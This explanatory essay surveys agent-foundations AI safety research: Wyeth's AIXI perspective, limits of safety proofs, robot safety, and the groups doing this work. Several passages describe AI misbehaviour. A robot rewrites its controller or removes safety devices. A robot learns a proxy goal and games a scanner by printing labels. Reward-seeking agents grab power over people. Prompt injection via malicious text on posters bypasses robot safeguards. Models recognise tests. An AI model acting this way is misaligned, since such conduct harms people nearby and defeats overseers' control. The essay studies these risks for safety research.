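In his essay, Wyeth criticizes the field from the inside. He says that "we are confused about agency" signals membership in the research culture that grew up around MIRI, and is usually offered as a reason to delay AI until mathematicians have made more progress. He is about 65% confident that "confused" is the wrong description. Statistics, economics, game theory and learning theory already share many powerful concepts, and he thinks agency may simply be complicated, like life, where there are general principles such as evolution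 but organisms work by many different mechanisms. Wyeth would rather study particular confusions that matter for safety, such as what it would mean for people to be able to read what a learning system knows, or for a system to reliably let people correct it.

One commenter replied that the problem is with the concepts researchers already have, and that failures of expected-utility theory could be clues to a better theory, as problems with older ideas of space and time were before Einstein. Wyeth saw no reason to expect an elegant theory of agents with limited computing power. He also compared AI safety to landing on the Moon, where engineers had a definite goal and needed only the science that helped them reach it.

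Another commenter made the stronger objection that people who lack a concept can't easily tell that they lack it. A biologist who had just learned Linnaeus's classification of species might have felt that biology now made sense, without suspecting that evolution was missing. The same difficulty exists in every science at every stage, so it is weak evidence that a great discovery about agency is within reach.

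Wyeth and the commenter agreed that researchers don't yet have the concepts they need to make advanced AI safe, but disagreed about where to look for them. Wyeth thinks it is a mistake to study minds in general if the real question is, for example, what makes trust possible. The commenter thinks only a general understanding of minds would show which parts of a mind will last once it starts to modify itself. Demski and colleagues' theorem about successors gives some support for Wyeth's view, because it is a result about self-modification that doesn't require a general theory of minds. But it covers only a narrow class of rewrites.

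### A proof and its assumptions

A third argument is that researchers could find a theory exact enough to build an agent whose reasoning they fully understood. They would need only one such design. Paul Christiano doubts this is possible, because he expects good reasoning to be messy. Daniel Dewey, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, doubted that an exact theory would help much even if someone found it. AIXI is exact but hasn't been much use in building real systems.

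Wyeth's comments answer Christiano's doubt well. No method can verify every program, but programmers can still write programs they can verify. Similarly, reasoning could be messy in general and still allow one clean design. The answer to Dewey is weaker. Wyeth himself points out that an agent built from theory would fill up with learned knowledge its designers couldn't read. A clean design will also come too late if somebody else first builds a very capable system by ordinary machine learning.

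Proofs about agents also provide only limited guarantees. Programmers have mathematically checked all of seL4, the core of an operating system, against crashes and unsafe operations, but the proof assumes a fixed and known machine. *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* explains that AI systems, and robots especially, work in places their designers only partly understand. A proof that a robot will behave well is therefore only as reliable as its assumptions about those places.

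Engineers already use such proofs. Perlo and colleagues list several methods, including control barrier functions, which are formulas that stay at or above zero as long as a machine remains safe. For a delivery robot near the edge of a loading dock, a simple one is

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

where *d* is the distance to the edge, *v* is the robot's speed towards it and *b* is how hard it can brake. The fraction is its stopping distance, so a controller that never lets *h* fall below zero can always stop in time. At 2 metres per second with *b* = 4, the robot needs half a metre. If the floor is wet and *b* is really 1, it needs 2 metres, and the proven controller may drive it over the edge.

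The survey suggests proving instead that the robot acts correctly given what it knows. Such a proof would still hold on the wet floor, but a robot that believed the floor was dry would fall all the same. If the controller has to learn, guarantees become even harder to get. Most of them apply to simple settings and require enormous amounts of data. A standard result for a learner that picks a rule from a finite set *H* guarantees an error rate of at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of independent examples is

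$$n \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\Big(\ln |H| + \ln \frac{1}{\delta}\Big)$$

For a small network with a million on-off settings, a 1% error rate and 95% confidence, this comes to about 69 million examples. Networks often do well with far fewer, and this result can't explain why. It also assumes realizability, meaning that some rule in the set is exactly right.

The wet floor is an ordinary gap in a model, and an engineer who thinks of it can allow for it. Other gaps are easier to miss. A proof that the robot will stay on the dock relies on its controller running the same program, so the proof no longer applies once the robot updates that program. The proof may also rely on the robot being able to affect the braking system only through its official commands. This seems to be the best argument for studying embedded agents, because it doesn't depend on future AI resembling any ideal. But the argument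 is limited, because putting the brake controller on a separate chip that the robot can't rewrite would protect both assumptions fairly cheaply, at least until the robot is capable enough to get around the barrier.

### Predicting systems that nobody designed

The most ambitious argument is that a theory of agency could predict the behaviour of any agent, including a neural network that nobody understands. Rice and Manheim didn't find anyone at MIRI who made this argument, though some critics seemed to think MIRI believed it. John Wentworth, another safety researcher, does make it. He compares the theory he wants to statistical mechanics, which lets physicists calculate the pressure of a gas without following every molecule. A similar theory of agents would let someone predict a network's choices without analysing every weight.

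One objection is that trained systems may not resemble ideal agents. The results from language models playing prisoner's dilemmas give some support to both sides, since one simple rule described several of the models quite well, but not all of them.

Wyeth defends the comparison with ideal agents in *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* (2026), though he warns that his career gives him a reason to think well of AIXI. He notes that AIXI combines prediction with the pursuit of reward, and that developers train language models first to predict text and then with rewards. He thinks objections about embedded agency may matter less than people expected, because AI is improving fairly gradually. So far, self-improvement looks more like faster software engineering than like a program proving theorems about its own replacement, so the Löbian obstacle hasn't mattered in the way researchers expected.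 But he concedes that AIXI plans explicitly, whereas training by reward produces behaviour without revealing the plan behind it.

A commenter objected that AIXI has whatever goal its designer writes into it, so studying it can't show whether training gives a system the intended goal, a problem known as inner alignment. Alex Turner makes the related point that reward shapes a trained system's behaviour without necessarily becoming its goal. Wyeth replied to the commenter that AIXI has to learn what produces its rewards, and that a bad prior could leave it with a lasting false belief about this, which might look much like having the wrong goal.

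He also expects that a system trained by reward on a wide range of tasks may come to pursue reward in general. It could instead have learned some other goal that happened to earn reward until, for example, the year changed. But he asks why such a change would spoil the system's goal and leave its abilities intact. This is a fair question when the other goal depends on an arbitrary date, but less so when both goals are equally natural. Suppose a company trains the delivery robot in a building where the only way to make the scanner read a label is to deliver a parcel. "Deliver parcels" and "make the scanner read labels" then earn exactly the same reward. Once the robot can print labels, it can achieve the second goal without the first, and learning to print them doesn't make it any worse at moving parcels.

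Even if Wyeth is right, a system that pursued reward wouldn't be safe. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter review arguments that agents like AIXI would seek power, including power over people, to control their own reward, and propose a variant meant to avoid this. Wyeth hopes for a system that does little damage while it keeps asking people what they want. He doesn't claim to have designed one, and expects theorems about AIXI to hold for real systems only approximately, in the long run.

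The history of AI favours the sceptics. Developers built today's language models without a solution to the five-and-ten problem or a finished theory of logical uncertainty. Wyeth notes that Shane Legg studied AIXI before he co-founded DeepMind, and that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has recommended related mathematics for understanding how networks generalise. Their interest suggests the ideas are fruitful but doesn't show that any system depends on them, and Wyeth admits that researchers who ignored AIXI are harder to notice. Still, this history doesn't show that safety will need no theory. Developers can find poor performance in tests and fix it by trial and error, but that method works badly for a failure that happens only once or that a system can hide.

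### What makes robots dangerous now

Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson report that most current work on the safety of intelligent robots concerns systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions and people who misuse them. This suggests that paradoxes of prediction and proof are not the main way that being physical makes AI dangerous. In trials with real robots, researchers got around safety measures by putting malicious text on posters and bags, and the attack kept working when the lighting, distance and viewing angle changed. A robot may also be able to describe a danger in words and still act unsafely when it meets one.

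Perlo and colleagues give similar examples. Researchers have shown that prompts can get around the safeguards of robots run by language models. Robots trained in simulation can misbehave in real buildings, and a robot with poor common sense might put a full glass of milk on a tilted table. Fixing these failures doesn't require a new decision theory. Engineers can work on them with better training data, protection against hostile text and more realistic tests, though they haven't solved them.

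Ordinary robot safety is mostly about collisions. Existing standards limit dangerous impacts, and factories put fences around many robots that have to touch things. Alt and colleagues argue that preventing collisions isn't enough for a general-purpose robot, which could hurt someone without hitting them, for example by handing a knife to a toddler. That failure, too, would come mainly from misunderstanding the situation, not from how the robot models itself.

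Alt and colleagues' list of possible future dangers is closer to the theory. A robot that can reach its own hardware might remove a safety device or interfere with its reward. Robots might build other robots, including copies of themselves. Switching off a whole fleet could mean visiting many warehouses and homes, whereas an operator can stop a program on a server from her desk. They present these dangers as intuitions about more advanced machines, not as observations. In response, they are starting Convergent Robotics, a research group that will try to make advanced robots misbehave. It will use real robots from the beginning because they expect models to recognise a simulation as a test.

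### Who does the work now

MIRI, where most of this research began, no longer leads it. *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) announced that the institute was parting ways with its agent foundations team. According to Wyeth, MIRI now concentrates on communication and education. One reader of the newsletter asked why an organisation that wanted a pause in AI development wouldn't support research to do during the pause. The change is evidence of what MIRI thought most urgent, but doesn't show that the research had failed.

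The work continues in small groups. Demski has continued to study trust between agents, and Kosoy describes her own programme on the theory of learning in *The Learning Theoretic Agenda Status 2023* (2023). One reader of that post praised her programme but thought safety research based on AIXI was overrated compared with plans to have AI systems do the research. *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2024* (2024) has a separate entry for Alex Altair's work on agent foundations.

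The newest group is AIXI Labs, a non-profit in London that Wyeth announced in July 2026. Its core team is Wyeth, Hutter and Aram Ebtekar. They plan to prove theorems about variants of AIXI and then adapt the best ideas to agents built on language models. Their funders include the UK's AI Security Institute, whose interest is broader than AIXI. The institute's *Learning Theory* agenda is about how training shapes a system's behaviour in new situations, because a system can do well in training and still act unsafely elsewhere.

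*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 50 to 100 full-time researchers work on sparse coding, a method of breaking a network's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Sparse coding is one of many topics in the study of how networks work inside.

The prospect of powerful AI has also changed what some theorists do. In mid-2025, Wyeth thought human-level AI within a few years was less likely than not, but likely enough that he should publish safety-relevant work quickly and worry less about academic success. In the introduction to the post series *AIXI Agent foundations*, he proposes turning the complaints about AIXI as an embedded agent into rigorous claims. He expects that many of the problems can be fixed or never arise in practice.

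Nobody seems to have shown yet that this research has made a deployed AI system safer. In March 2026 Wyeth still hoped to put safety methods inspired by AIXI into practice. The infra-Bayesian agent runs only on small problems, and logical induction remains impractical. The theory has been more useful as a source of tests. Researchers now use Newcomb's problem and games between copies of the same model to study language models. These tests can show how a model treats its copies, but a developer who dislikes the result still has to change the model by ordinary training.
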